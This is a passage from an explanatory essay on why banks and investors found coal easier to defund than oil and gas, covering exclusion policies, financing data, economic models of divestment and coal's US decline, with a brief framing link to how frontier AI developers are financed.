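# Why coal was easier to defund than oil and gas, and which of them frontier AI resembles

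## How far have coal, oil and gas actually been defunded?

To defund an industry is to cut off its outside money and insurance. Climate campaigners have tried to do this to coal, oil and gas since the early 2010s, mainly by pressing banks, insurers and investors to adopt exclusion policies. These are published rules against doing some or all business with an industry, and economists also call them exit policies. The World Bank Group adopted the first one for coal in 2013, according to *200 and Counting*, a 2023 survey by the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group that favours a move to clean energy. Most large Western banks and many insurers followed after the Paris climate agreement of 2015.

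Most of the coal rules concern thermal coal, which power stations and boilers burn for electricity or heat. Rules on oil and gas are fewer, and they tend to cover only particular places or kinds of project. The reason coal was the easier target also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because they too raise large sums from lenders and investors. Coal is the obvious precedent for judging whether those lenders and investors could hold an industry back, but it needs careful handling because many banks have promised to leave coal while the total financing that banks worldwide supply to it has hardly changed.

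### The ways money reaches a fossil fuel company

A company that wants to build a coal mine or gas terminal can use project finance, a loan for that project alone that is repaid from the project's earnings. It can also use corporate finance, which means loans or bonds for the whole company to spend as it likes. A bank that refuses project finance for a new coal plant may therefore still lend to the company building it, and the company may spend that money on the plant.

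Corporate loans come as term loans, which provide a lump sum to be repaid by a set date, or as revolving credit facilities, which work much like a credit card with an agreed limit. Several banks often provide a large loan jointly, as a syndicated loan. A company can also sell bonds, which are debts to investors, or shares, which are portions of its ownership. Banks typically underwrite these sales, arranging them and finding buyers for a fee. Most of the money then comes from the investors, and any debt does not stay on the bank's books.

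Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), a yearly count by a coalition of campaign groups, covers financing by the world's 65 largest banks for coal, oil and gas combined. In 2025 only 4.2% of the deals were purely project finance, and share issues made up less than 2% of the money. Most of the rest was corporate debt, split fairly evenly between loans and bonds, whereas loans were a clear majority in 2022. A bank whose rules cover only project finance therefore leaves most of its fossil fuel business untouched. A bank whose rules cover loans but not underwriting also leaves much of it untouched, though a smaller share.

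Revolving credit facilities account for 39.7% of the finance in these data. Some banks object to including them, since a company may never draw on its credit line. The coalition counts the full limit every time a bank grants or renews one, arguing that a standing credit line keeps a company creditworthy. Both points seem fair, but the totals measure what banks commit, which can be much more than companies spend.

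A mine or power station is hard to run without insurance, and even harder to borrow against. A bank that lends against a single power station has little to collect if the station burns down uninsured, so an insurer's refusal can stop a project that banks would otherwise fund. Insurers are also large investors, as IEEFA points out, and can refuse to hold a coal company's bonds and shares as well as refuse to cover its plants.

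### What an exclusion policy contains

Few of these policies are flat refusals. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, the Harvard Business School economists Green and Vallee (2024) collected 126 coal policy statements that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021. They found that the typical statement sets different rules for projects and companies, for mining and power generation, and for new and old plants, and tightens its limits over the years. They therefore described every possible financing by 16 attributes, such as whether it is for a new plant, whether the coal is thermal, and what share of the parent company's revenue comes from coal. They then rewrote each policy as a logical formula that shows whether it bans a given financing in a given year.

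Two of Green and Vallee's examples, MUFG (Japan's largest bank) and Barclays (a large British bank), show how much policies with the same label can differ.

| What a borrower wants money for | MUFG | Barclays |
|---|---|---|
| A new coal power plant | Banned from 2020 | Banned from 2019 |
| Expansion of an existing coal power plant | Allowed | Banned from 2019 |
| A new or larger thermal coal mine | Allowed | Banned from 2019 |
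| A mine that removes a mountaintop to reach the coal | Banned from 2020 | Banned from 2019 |
| General purposes, at a company with over 50% of revenue from thermal coal | Allowed | Banned from 2020 |
| The same, with over 30% of revenue | Allowed | Banned from 2025 |
| The same, with over 10% of revenue | Allowed | Banned from 2030 |

A power company that earns 40% of its revenue from coal and wants a general loan could borrow from MUFG in any year. It could have borrowed from Barclays in 2024 but not in 2025, and to borrow from Barclays in 2030 it would have to cut coal to a tenth of its revenue. This falling limit is the part of the Barclays policy that applies to whole companies, and it gives them time and a reason to cut back on coal.

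To measure the difference, Green and Vallee drew up a list of hypothetical financings and calculated the fraction that each bank's policy forbids in a given year. Scores run from 0, if the policy forbids none of them, to 1, if it forbids all of them. At the strictest point each policy will reach, MUFG scores 0.14 and Barclays 0.93. Scores for all the banks with policies cluster at very weak, middling and very strong levels, so counting policies hides large differences in their strength.

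The score grades only the text of a bank's policy, and the figure for Barclays rests on terms that do not fully bind until 2030. Urgewald, a German campaign group that tracks coal finance, finds that Barclays' yearly coal finance rose by 34% between 2022 and 2025, to $1.6 billion, as the Canadian Mining Journal reports. NatWest was the only British bank in that account to reduce its coal finance, which it cut by half. Barclays could have increased its coal finance without breaking its rules, because they let it lend freely to a large utility that owns many coal plants but earns less than 30% of its revenue from them. Still, Green and Vallee find that, across their whole sample up to 2021, banks with stricter written policies cut coal finance by more.

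### Where the gaps lie

The widest gap in banks' restrictions on coal is corporate finance. Green and Vallee found that banks banned project finance for coal earlier and more strictly than corporate finance. Yet corporate loans and underwriting now make up most of the finance banks supply to coal, according to *Banks and Coal*, a briefing by BankTrack, which campaigns on bank lending. The policy of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for example, bars direct finance for coal mining but allows general-purpose finance for coal companies that meet certain criteria, according to Valori's *Sul carbone le banche si dividono*.

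The same article, from an Italian news site, describes a case from Michigan. The J.H. Campbell coal plant was due to close on 31 May 2025, after more than six decades, but the US Department of Energy ordered it to stay open. That November its owner, Consumers Energy, renewed a $1.1 billion credit line with a group of banks led by JPMorgan. Because the banks lent to the company rather than the plant, a ban on project finance would not have applied to the credit line, however the company used the money.

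Another common exception is for existing clients. Some banks still offer their current coal clients types of finance that they would refuse to new ones, and some exempt firms that earn only a small share of their revenue from coal. The exemption for existing clients weakens a policy most at the banks with the largest coal businesses, because they have the most clients to exempt.

Most coal policies leave out metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use in blast furnaces. The MUFG and Barclays wording above bans it only if the mine removes a mountaintop. Urgewald's *Still Burning* (2025) uses a tracker of coal policies at 318 large financial institutions, kept by the French campaign group Reclaim Finance. Of these institutions, 146 restrict coal, but only 14 of their policies extend to metallurgical coal, and most of the 14 apply only to individual projects. Banks provided $21.96 billion to companies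 developing metallurgical coal mines between 2022 and 2024, according to Urgewald's *Metallurgical Coal Flush with Nearly $22 Billion from Banks* (2025). Only about 10% of top commercial banks have coal policies that include the railways and ports that carry coal, according to *Unloading Coal Exposure*, from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation.

### How many institutions have policies, and how strong they are

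In April 2023, IEEFA listed 202 institutions with coal policies, up from 101 four years earlier. The list included 87 banks, 51 insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), and 36 asset managers and owners such as pension funds. Most of the others were public lenders and export credit agencies. To qualify, a bank or insurer needed more than $10 billion in assets, and an asset manager or owner needed more than $50 billion under management. Europe accounted for 114 of the 202. However, IEEFA's threshold for what counted as a policy was low, and it noted that the three largest asset managers, BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, had either weak coal policies or none.

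The number of new policies seems to have peaked early in this decade. IEEFA counted 35 in 2020, 31 in 2021 and 5 in 2022, and found no more up to the time of its survey. Institutions that already had policies kept tightening them for a while, with 64 upgrades in 2021 and 46 in 2022.

Newer counts show a modest retreat. Banking on Climate Chaos, drawing on Reclaim Finance's trackers, finds that 44 of the 65 largest banks had a coal policy in May 2026, down from 46 a year before. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs replaced their coal exclusions with a promise to review deals case by case. Santander loosened its rules so it can finance more companies that get over 25% of their revenue from thermal coal power. Most banks have not followed. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate pact among banks, closed in October 2025, but Niko Lusiani of the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, told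 Valori that the great majority of the banks that left it have kept their coal policies.

Outside the very largest banks, the share with a coal policy is lower. It is 46% in Reclaim Finance's sample of 318 institutions. Husing, Moraes and Macfarland, using a survey by the ratings and data company S&P Global, find that 31% of banks either restrict coal finance or do not finance coal at all. Bank size probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the 68% among the top 65, since Green and Vallee found that size was the best predictor of whether a bank had a coal policy and how strict it was. Only a minority of banks have strict policies, even among the largest. Stand.earth's *Three Years After Glasgow*, which presents Urgewald's findings from 2025, reports that 24 of the 99 largest commercial banks plan to end finance for coal companies by 2030 in rich countries and 2040 elsewhere.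 WRI, which is not one of the campaign groups, similarly estimates that about 20% of major banks have set phase-out deadlines.

For oil and gas, the comparable count is 34 of the 65 largest banks, against 44 for coal. The policies differ more in what they cover. Several of the North American oil and gas policies did little more than rule out financing for drilling in the Arctic, and the banks most often defined the Arctic as a single wildlife refuge in Alaska. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of Montreal and Royal Bank of Canada have since dropped or weakened even those restrictions, and Reclaim Finance now gives 12 of the 15 North American banks in the sample a score of zero for oil and gas.

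Policies on liquefied natural gas, which is chilled for shipment by sea, are even weaker. Only 5 of the 65 banks refuse project finance for all new export terminals, and another 8 refuse it for some. Just two fully or partly restrict corporate finance for companies that develop new terminals. In 2026 Nordea, a Nordic bank, added new gas terminals to its exclusions, but it had also withdrawn its limits on general finance for companies that earn more than 5% of their revenue from Arctic or shale production.

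The rules for oil and gas mostly cover only single projects, the smallest channel for finance, whereas a fair number of the coal rules extend to whole companies. One exception is La Banque Postale, a French bank with strict policies on oil and gas, which provided no finance in 2025 to the fossil fuel companies that the coalition tracks. However, it is one of the smaller fossil fuel lenders in the sample and had little business to give up.

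### Pledges against money

At the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021, governments agreed to phase down coal power, and many large banks promised to cut the emissions of the companies they finance. The September 2026 edition of Urgewald's *Still Banking on Coal* tracks the loans and underwriting that 744 commercial banks have since supplied to companies in the thermal coal business. Valori gives the annual totals as $114 billion in 2022, $120 billion in 2023, $115 billion in 2024 and $118 billion in 2025.

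These figures are more reliable on the trend, which is roughly flat, than on the level. A year earlier, Urgewald counted 650 banks and estimated $132 billion for 2022, $123 billion for 2023 and $130 billion for 2024, according to Axios' *Global financial industry retreat from coal hasn't cut its funding* (2025). The new edition is lower for all three years, by about $36 billion in total, so the two series should not be joined. But neither shows a sizeable decline. Katrin Ganswindt of Urgewald said of the earlier figures, "It's as if Glasgow never happened," as reported in White's Bloomberg article *Banks pour $385B into coal since COP26* (2025).

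Banking on Climate Chaos finds that the 65 largest banks committed $906 billion to all fossil fuels in 2025. That is the same as in 2021 before adjusting for inflation, though the total had fallen to $727 billion in 2023. In 2025, 26 of the banks reduced their fossil fuel finance and 39 increased it.

Dividing $118 billion by $906 billion does not give coal's share, because the two reports count differently. Urgewald covers 744 banks and thermal coal alone. The coalition's total covers 65 banks and every fossil fuel, including metallurgical coal and the power stations that burn gas, and scales each deal by the share of the company's business that is in fossil fuels of any kind. This difference probably also explains why the reports seem to disagree about coal. The coalition reports that finance from the 65 banks for companies with plans to expand coal mining rose by nearly 77% in 2025, and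 for those expanding coal power by 40%, but Urgewald's total hardly shows this surge. Many of these companies, most of them Chinese, also do other fossil fuel business, which the coalition's method would count too. The order of magnitude still holds despite the differences in method. The 65 banks provided $481 billion in 2025 to companies expanding oil and gas alone, about four times what Urgewald finds for all thermal coal from more than ten times as many banks.

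Both reports come from groups that campaign for banks to stop this lending. They are not independent of each other, since Urgewald co-authors Banking on Climate Chaos and builds its coal report on data collected for it. Campaigners have some incentive to count generously, for example by including undrawn credit lines. But banks can check their figures in Banking on Climate Chaos before publication, and the data leave out most loans that a bank makes on its own, finance from state institutions and private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks), so the true total for fossil fuels may well be higher. The finding that coal finance has stayed flat is also awkward for groups that have spent a decade asking banks for coal policies, which is some reason to believe it.

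Coal finance fell sharply in some places even though the world total stayed flat. Banks with headquarters in the European Union cut theirs by 46% between 2022 and 2025, from $4.8 billion to $2.6 billion, the Canadian Mining Journal reports. Their finance for all fossil fuels fell by only about $9.4 billion between 2021 and 2025, or roughly 6% based on the shares in Banking on Climate Chaos. This is the clearest sign that coal was easier to defund in actual lending as well as in bank policies. But EU banks supplied only about 4% of the world's bank finance for coal in 2022, so even a complete exit would have barely changed the total. Chinese banks, which provided 62% of the money over the four years, rarely restrict coal at home. Coal was easier to defund than oil and gas in the policies of large Western banks and in the lending of some regions, but it was not defunded worldwide.

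## When does refusing to finance an industry hurt it?

Refusing to finance a company hurts it only if the company needs the money and cannot get it elsewhere on similar terms. Economists mostly argue about whether companies can find replacement finance, which is money from new lenders or investors that fills the gap left by those who withdraw. Worldwide bank lending to coal stayed flat while EU banks cut theirs by almost half, which could be a sign of replacement finance. But the banks that lent more may have lent to different companies, so world totals cannot show whether the companies that lost EU loans replaced them.

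### Selling shares

Shares are probably the easiest kind of finance to replace. A company receives money from its shares only when it issues them, so a pension fund that sells its coal shares to another investor takes no money out of the coal company. The sale can still hurt the company if it lowers the share price, because the company must then give up more of its future profits for each dollar it raises from new shares. This raises its cost of capital, the yearly return it must offer to attract investors, and some projects stop being worthwhile.

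Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, built the first formal model of how refusing to finance polluting firms affects them. When green investors refuse a firm's shares, fewer people hold them, so each remaining holder carries more of the firm's risk and wants a lower price. If the price falls far enough, the firm gains by cleaning up and winning the green investors back. Using what they considered realistic numbers, Heinkel and colleagues found that green investors would need to control more than 20% of funds before any polluting firm cleaned up. Evidence at the time suggested that they controlled 10% or less.

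Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reduced the effect to a short formula for the extra cost of capital that "dirty" companies face compared with clean ones:

extra cost of capital ≈ P × D × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)

- P is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, which they set at 6%.
- D is the dirty companies' share of the stock market, 27%. They counted a US company as dirty if the index provider FTSE left it out of its index of socially responsible firms.
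- g is the share of investors' money that refuses dirty shares, 2%.
- r is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares, 0.93, where 1 would mean that they always move together.

A dirty company would pay 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points) more to raise money than a clean one, or about $44,000 a year on $1 billion.

The effect is so small partly because other investors have to absorb few extra dirty shares. If 2% of the money refuses these shares, the other investors need to increase their holdings of them by only about 2%, which is the term g/(1 − g). Dirty and clean shares are also close substitutes. The term (1 − r²) is the part of the risk in dirty shares that clean shares do not also carry, here about 14%, and investors want a higher return only for that part. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that some investors will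 therefore hold more dirty shares "for almost no inducement".

Other inputs do not change the result much. The highest estimates of g, around 33%, come from industry groups that promote this kind of investing, and they give roughly 11 basis points. A narrower definition of dirty companies, with a correlation of 0.8, gives 0.79 basis points. In a later summary, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) argue that refusers would need to hold over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

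They also tested the prediction against share prices. When a company joined FTSE's socially responsible index, its share price rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from zero.

Coal makes up far less than 27% of the stock market, so the effect is even smaller. If the refused companies were 1% of the market, the formula would give only about 0.1 basis points, even if their shares moved independently of everything else. Coal shares are more volatile than the market, which would raise the figure, but hardly enough to matter. Because coal is so small, refusing it costs investors little, and it also costs other investors little to take on the refused shares.

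Some evidence suggests a larger effect. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2023) cites research by Gormsen and colleagues on what managers tell investors in quarterly earnings calls. Managers of polluting firms thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to green firms between 2016 and 2021, which is hundreds of times the formula's estimate. The managers may have been considering more expensive loans or future carbon laws as well as share sales, so the two figures probably do not measure the same thing. Still, what managers believe about the cost of capital affects which projects they approve.

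Expected laws also matter in a rival model of the share market. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (Ewers, Donges and colleagues, 2019) simulates investors who influence each other's beliefs about whether governments will impose strong climate policy. Once they expect such a policy, socially responsible investors sell for good, and ordinary investors sell because they expect losses. At first the share price barely moves, because unconvinced investors buy what the others sell. Once too few unconvinced investors remain, the price collapses. It can be enough for 10–20% of investors to be socially responsible.

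The result depends on beliefs spreading faster than investors trade, and the model assumes that a collapse in the share price stops extraction directly. The model is best read as showing how investors might come to expect regulation, since the money that socially responsible investors withdraw has almost no effect by itself.

### Selling or voting

If selling shares does so little, shareholders might do better to keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling with voting in a model where each firm can pay a fixed cost to stop polluting. When some investors sell, selfish investors buy more shares at the lower price, so firms' market value falls by only part of the cost of cleaning up. If 30% of investors sell and cleaning up costs $100 million, each firm's value falls by $30 million. Fewer than 30% of firms then clean up, and possibly none if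 selfish investors are willing enough to take on risk.

Voting works much better than selling shares in their model. For example, the chemical company DuPont could have prevented $350 million of harm by spending $19 million. A small shareholder with a varied portfolio might lose 19 cents if the company cleaned up, while society would gain a net $331 million. Anyone who cares even slightly about other people would vote for the cleanup, which passes if such people are a majority. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, nobody would sell their shares unless some investors valued a dollar of harm to others at four cents or more of their own money.

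Broccardo and colleagues accept that selling works better than voting when most investors are purely selfish, though it still does not achieve the best outcome for society. Coal also differs from their DuPont example. The banks and insurers that campaigners targeted have no vote as lenders and insurers, so refusing business is one of the few ways they can apply pressure. DuPont could have made the same products with less pollution, but a thermal coal mine has no clean way to produce coal that someone will burn. A vote on a mining company's future is therefore closer to a vote on whether to close it, and shareholders could lose much more than 19 cents.

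### Why bank loans are harder to replace

Berk and van Binsbergen extend their argument to new investment, saying that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little because plenty of other investors will fund it. Green and Vallee reply that this is much truer of shares than of bank debt.

A bank that has lent to a mining company for ten years knows its accounts, its managers and how it behaved in the last slump. A new bank must learn all this or charge more for the added risk, so changing banks is expensive. A borrower can also approach only some of the world's lenders. Many banks work mainly in their own region, and a fund that buys bonds may have no staff to supervise a long loan for a power station. Few institutions can take over a coal company's loans, whereas anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares. Green and Vallee therefore expect refusal to work in bank lending even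 when a fairly small share of lenders take part.

The company's need for outside money matters as much. Green and Vallee expect refusing finance to have little effect on firms that can fund investment from past profits or need little equipment. Coal mines and power stations cost a lot to build and take decades to pay for themselves, so their owners usually borrow.

Earlier evidence on lending is mixed. Green and Vallee cite work by Sachdeva and colleagues on Operation Choke Point, a US Department of Justice campaign that pushed banks to drop certain kinds of client, which found that those clients fully replaced the loans they lost. Green and Vallee think this happened because only a few banks took part, whereas most of coal's big lenders adopted some kind of policy restricting coal finance. The main evidence that the number of participating lenders matters is their own finding that coal companies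 could replace only a limited part of the finance they lost.

### When dearer money makes a company dirtier

Even a refusal that raises a company's costs may not have the effect its supporters want. Hartzmark and Shue ranked firms by their greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, and the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the cleanest fifth. When capital became more expensive, the dirtiest firms' emissions per dollar rose, while the cleanest firms' hardly changed.

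Hartzmark and Shue argue that a higher cost of capital makes quick returns more attractive than distant ones. A cement maker short of money will run its old kiln harder instead of building a cleaner one that pays off over twenty years. Their example is Martin Marietta, an American supplier of building materials, which invested heavily and cut its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 to 0.77 between 2016 and 2019. Undoing its efficiency gains since 2016 would add about a million tons of emissions a year, 30 times the yearly emissions of Travelers, an insurer with excellent environmental ratings.

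Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) reach a similar conclusion by studying company ownership. They find that firms cut emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds own more of their shares, even though the funds do not seem to file more shareholder proposals or oppose more directors. If they are right, a pension fund that sells its fossil fuel shares may leave those companies dirtier than if it had kept the shares.

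This is a serious objection to mild pressure on companies that could become cleaner, but it is weaker for coal, for two reasons. Hartzmark and Shue measure emissions per dollar of revenue, so a company that closes half its plants and runs the rest as before shows no improvement. They also accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would drive dirty firms out of business, which is what coal campaigners want. Their tests cover many causes of a higher cost of capital, such as industry slumps, and they assume that companies would react the same way to investors' refusals. Refusing to finance coal could still do harm if it stops a power company from building anything new but doesn't force it to close its old plants, which it may then run for longer.

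### Three numbers that decide the damage

Simple accounting brings these conditions together:

share of investment lost = dependence on outside finance × refusers' share of that finance × fraction not replaced

The table works this out for a made-up coal miner and a made-up oil major, meaning one of the largest oil companies.

| | Coal miner | Oil major |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investment that depends on outside finance | 0.7 | 0.2 |
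| Share of that finance that came from refusers | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Share of the lost finance that nobody replaces | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Share of investment lost | 0.32 | 0.002 |

Suppose a coal miner and a large oil company each plan to invest $1 billion. The miner needs $700 million from outside, including $420 million it would have borrowed from lenders that now refuse. It replaces a quarter of the $420 million and loses the other $315 million, almost a third of its planned investment. The oil company needs only $200 million from outside, because large oil companies pay for most of their investment from their own earnings. Lenders that now refuse would have supplied $20 million of that, and the company replaces all but $2 million.

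These numbers are illustrative, and only the 0.6 is based on an estimate. Green and Vallee calculate that the banks with coal policies by 2021 had previously supplied 60% of the industry's debt finance. That figure is probably too high for the whole industry today. It includes banks with weak policies, such as MUFG, which can still lend to coal companies in most cases. And Chinese banks, which now supply most of the world's bank finance for coal, rarely restrict it at home. The 0.6 is therefore a better estimate for a miner that relies on Western banks than for one in China.

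Because the three numbers are multiplied together, one low number is enough to protect a company. If the miner needed outside finance for only a fifth of its investment, it would lose 9% of its planned investment instead of 32%. Even if refusers supplied 60% of the oil major's outside finance instead of 10%, it would lose only 1.2% of its planned investment if it could still replace nine-tenths of the lost finance.

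The formula leaves out the price of replacement finance, which may be high enough to stop a project even when the money is available. It also covers only new investment. A mine that is already open and profitable can keep producing for years without borrowing, so a fall in investment takes time to reduce coal output. Insurance does not fit the formula well either, because a project that no insurer will accept may lose all its loans at once.

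The fraction of lost lending that is not replaced also depends on the refusing lenders' share of the business. When lenders with 60% of coal lending leave, the others would have to increase theirs by 150% to fill the gap. When lenders with 10% leave, the others need to lend only about 11% more. The miner's assumed fraction of 0.75 implies that its remaining lenders increase their lending by about 38%, and the oil major's 0.1 implies an increase of 10%. Much of the difference between the two fractions can therefore come from the refusing lenders' share, even if the other lenders are equally willing in both cases.

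### What happens when banks leave one by one

*The challenge of phasing-out fossil fuel finance in the banking sector* (Rickman, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2024) models how much of the financing the remaining banks can take over when others leave. Its data cover $7.1 trillion of loans and bonds that 709 banks supplied to fossil fuel companies between 2010 and 2021, 81% of it through syndicates of several banks. Banks replace each other in these syndicates. For instance, Deutsche Bank and UBS pulled out of fossil fuel deals with the American bank Citi, and Japan's Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho took a larger part.

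The simulation works as follows:

1. It starts from the fossil fuel deals of one year, 2021, and links 321 banks to the deals that each of them joined. The data do not show how much each bank contributed, so the model splits every deal equally.
2. It removes one bank at random, which leaves a hole in each of that bank's deals.
3. For each of these deals, it looks for a replacement among the banks that are still lending and are not already in the deal.
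4. A bank can step in only if it stays under a cap on the growth of its fossil fuel lending that year. With a cap of 10%, a bank with $1 billion of such lending can go up to $1.1 billion.
5. If no bank has room, the deal fails and the other banks in it withdraw their money too.
6. The model then removes the next bank, and continues until no banks are left.

If there is no cap on how much the remaining banks can lend, they replace the banks that leave, and the departures have almost no effect. With a cap, the first departures still have almost no effect, but once the remaining banks reach their limit, each further departure causes many deals to fail. A tighter cap brings this tipping point sooner. If the cap is below 100%, each dollar that a bank withdraws after the tipping point removes more than a dollar from the industry, because a failed deal also loses the money of the banks that wanted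 to stay. Far fewer banks need to leave if the largest go first, since the smaller ones cannot replace that much lending.

Rickman and colleagues also tested what happens if only one region's banks leave. In these runs, banks elsewhere face no cap, but they can join a deal only if they have previously lent alongside one of its remaining banks. When the EU's banks leave, less than 20% of their finance disappears, mostly because US banks replace the rest. The result is similar for Britain and Japan. When US banks leave, about a quarter disappears, compared with half for Canada and three-quarters for China, whose banks have few ties to foreign ones. If coal works in the same way, the EU banks that cut their coal finance most sharply were among the easiest to replace, and the Chinese banks that would be hardest to replace have shown little sign of leaving.

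The model probably understates replacement in one respect, because it leaves out private credit and other nonbank lenders. It may overstate it in another, since a new bank might hesitate to join a deal that others keep abandoning. When Rickman and colleagues limited the number of times a deal could find new banks, the tipping point came sooner. The cap is also hypothetical. The researchers suggest that regulators could create one through the international rules on bank capital, whereas exclusion policies bind only the banks that choose to adopt them.

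The main limitation for coal is that the data do not separate it from oil and gas. Banks in the model leave all fossil fuels at once, whereas most real banks with coal policies still lend freely to oil companies. Rickman and colleagues cite a report from Australia that Chinese and Japanese banks replaced Australian ones in large coal loans, but their model cannot show how common this was. Their cap on total fossil fuel lending might not prevent it either. Coal is a small part of most banks' fossil fuel lending, so a bank could double its coal loans and stay under the cap. To stop banks replacing each other in coal, regulators would need a cap on coal lending itself.

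## How much did falling profits and cheap substitutes open the door?

Losing bank loans does little harm to a coal company that can pay for new mines out of its own earnings. By 2015, several of the largest American coal companies could not do this, because cheaper fuels had taken much of their market.

Observers at the time thought falling profits and cheap substitutes made coal the natural first target. In June 2015, the week that Norway's $890 billion pension fund joined the move away from coal, *Divesting from coal is becoming more mainstream and it's about risk* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) called it "the easy fossil fuel to divest from" because it was already declining in rich countries. When the asset manager BlackRock excluded some coal holdings in January 2020, Tim Buckley of IEEFA told S&P Global (2020) that coal was losing its competitiveness while renewable energy got cheaper every year.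 Both were talking about investors, but the argument is at least as strong for lenders, who earn only interest if the borrower thrives and can lose the whole loan if the borrower fails.

### How coal lost its American market

US coal output fell by 37% between 2008 and 2016, from 1,172 million to 739 million short tons (a short ton is about 0.9 tonnes). Coal mining jobs fell from 87,000 to 52,000. About 40% of the drop in output came before the end of 2014, when few banks had coal policies, and the rest in 2015 and 2016, when banks were only starting to adopt them.

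Four changes hurt coal in these years. Drillers learned to extract gas from shale by fracking, which means cracking the rock with water at high pressure, and the price of gas fell. Power companies that owned both gas and coal plants could then run the gas plants more and the coal plants less. Electricity use also stopped growing, so new gas plants and wind farms mostly took sales from existing plants. New air pollution rules forced owners of old coal plants to install expensive equipment or close them. Finally, many states began to require power companies to buy some renewable energy.

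Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock (2018), in *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors*, estimate how much each of these factors contributed. For most of them, they compare states using monthly data from 2001 to 2016. Gas prices, renewable energy requirements and most air pollution rules changed at different times in different states, so they could estimate how coal's share of electricity responded to each.

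That method cannot measure the effect of a rule that began everywhere on the same date, as the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards did in 2015. For this rule, the study used the closure plans that power companies file each year with the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office. Between early 2011, just before the government proposed the rule, and early 2012, just after it became final, companies added 7.2 gigawatts of coal plant closures to their plans for 2015 (a large coal plant has a capacity of about one gigawatt). Lower forecasts of gas prices explain 2.0 gigawatts of these, and the study attributes the other 5.2 to the rule, though that estimate is rough and its margin of error includes zero.

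| Cause | Change in yearly US coal output, 2008 to 2016 (million short tons) |
|---|---|
| Gas became cheaper relative to coal | −397 |
| Lower electricity demand | −32 |
| Air pollution rules | −28 |
| State renewable energy requirements | −9 |
| More coal burned per unit of electricity | +14 |
| Power plants' coal use that the model does not explain | +85 |
| Industrial use, changes in stocks and other | −65 |
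| Metallurgical coal and exports | −2 |
| Total (after rounding) | −433 |

Cheap gas accounts for 92% of the fall, air pollution rules for 6% and renewable energy requirements for 2%. The 92% is less exact than its standard error of 2.5 percentage points suggests, because that error reflects only the uncertainty in the comparison of states. The unexplained 85 million tons is also larger than the effects of demand, air rules and renewable requirements combined. But the effect of gas is so large that this uncertainty is very unlikely to change its rank as the largest cause. The results were similar when Coglianese and colleagues used only the price changes they could trace to shale gas in or near each state.

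Other studies attribute a smaller share of coal's decline to gas, partly because they use a different baseline. Houser, Bordoff and Marsters (2017) attribute 49% of the decline to cheap gas, 26% to weaker electricity demand than expected and 18% to renewable energy. They measured the decline against government forecasts from 2006, which assumed that electricity use would keep growing. If forecast sales were 120 tons and actual sales fell from 100 to 70, the decline would be 50 tons against the forecast but 30 against earlier sales. The extra 20 tons come from growth in demand that never happened. The forecast may be the better baseline for lenders, because they would have based their loans on expected sales.

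Wind and solar had little effect on coal up to 2016 but have had a much larger effect since. The International Energy Agency's *Coal 2025* (2025) reports that US coal use has fallen by an average of 6% a year over the past 15 years. The US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that wind and solar will supply almost 22% of US electricity in 2027, up from 18% in 2025, while coal's share falls from 17% to 15%. The European Union's coal use fell by more than 10% in both 2023 and 2024.

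### Bankrupt miners and their lenders

In 2014 Kevin Crutchfield, who ran the miner Alpha Natural Resources, told investors that the coal market was "extremely challenging", according to the Center for American Progress (2014), a left-leaning research group. He blamed low prices for thermal and metallurgical coal, cheap gas, and imports, mainly from Colombia. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016, and Peabody Energy, the largest American coal miner, that April. All three had bought rival miners in 2011, when coal prices were high, and Arch and Peabody had borrowed billions of dollars to do it.

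American bankruptcy law let the companies keep operating while they renegotiated their debts, and Arch and Peabody each emerged with roughly $5 billion less debt. Their lenders lost less than that because they received most of the shares in the reorganised companies in return. Lenders with a legal claim on the mines had priority over ordinary bondholders, who fared worse, so the banks' own losses were probably a small part of the total. Even so, banks had enough financial reason to be wary of coal in 2016 without considering the climate.

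Falling profits also make a miner more dependent on banks. Suppose a miner sells 20 million tons a year and spends $40 to produce each ton. It also pays $100 million a year in interest and $150 million a year to keep its mines in working order.

- At $55 a ton, it has $50 million left after paying for everything.
- At $48 a ton, it is $90 million short. If a $500 million loan also falls due that year, it must find $590 million.
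- At $80 a ton, it has $550 million left, and can repay the same loan without asking anyone for money.

At $48 a ton the miner's share price has probably collapsed, so selling new shares would raise little. Bond investors can easily buy something else. That leaves the miner's banks, which may lend if they can take the mines as security. A fall of only 13% in the price of coal has made the miner depend on bank loans it could previously do without.

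*Following the Money* (Schwerhoff and Sy, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds that many loans to coal companies come due long before the mines and power stations are expected to close. A coal power station typically operates for about 40 years, so its owner may have to refinance several times. Peabody was unable to refinance some of its debt in 2019, two years after it left bankruptcy, and the power companies Sandy Creek and InterGen had the same trouble in 2020 and 2021. By then lenders could have refused because of weak profits, climate policies or both, and these cases alone don't show which mattered more.

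### How substitutes protect a bank from blame

A bank that refuses to finance a power station may have to explain where the electricity will come from instead. For coal plants, this became easy once gas was cheap. The utility could build a gas plant or a wind farm with a loan from the same bank, so the bank would keep its client and nobody could plausibly accuse it of causing blackouts.

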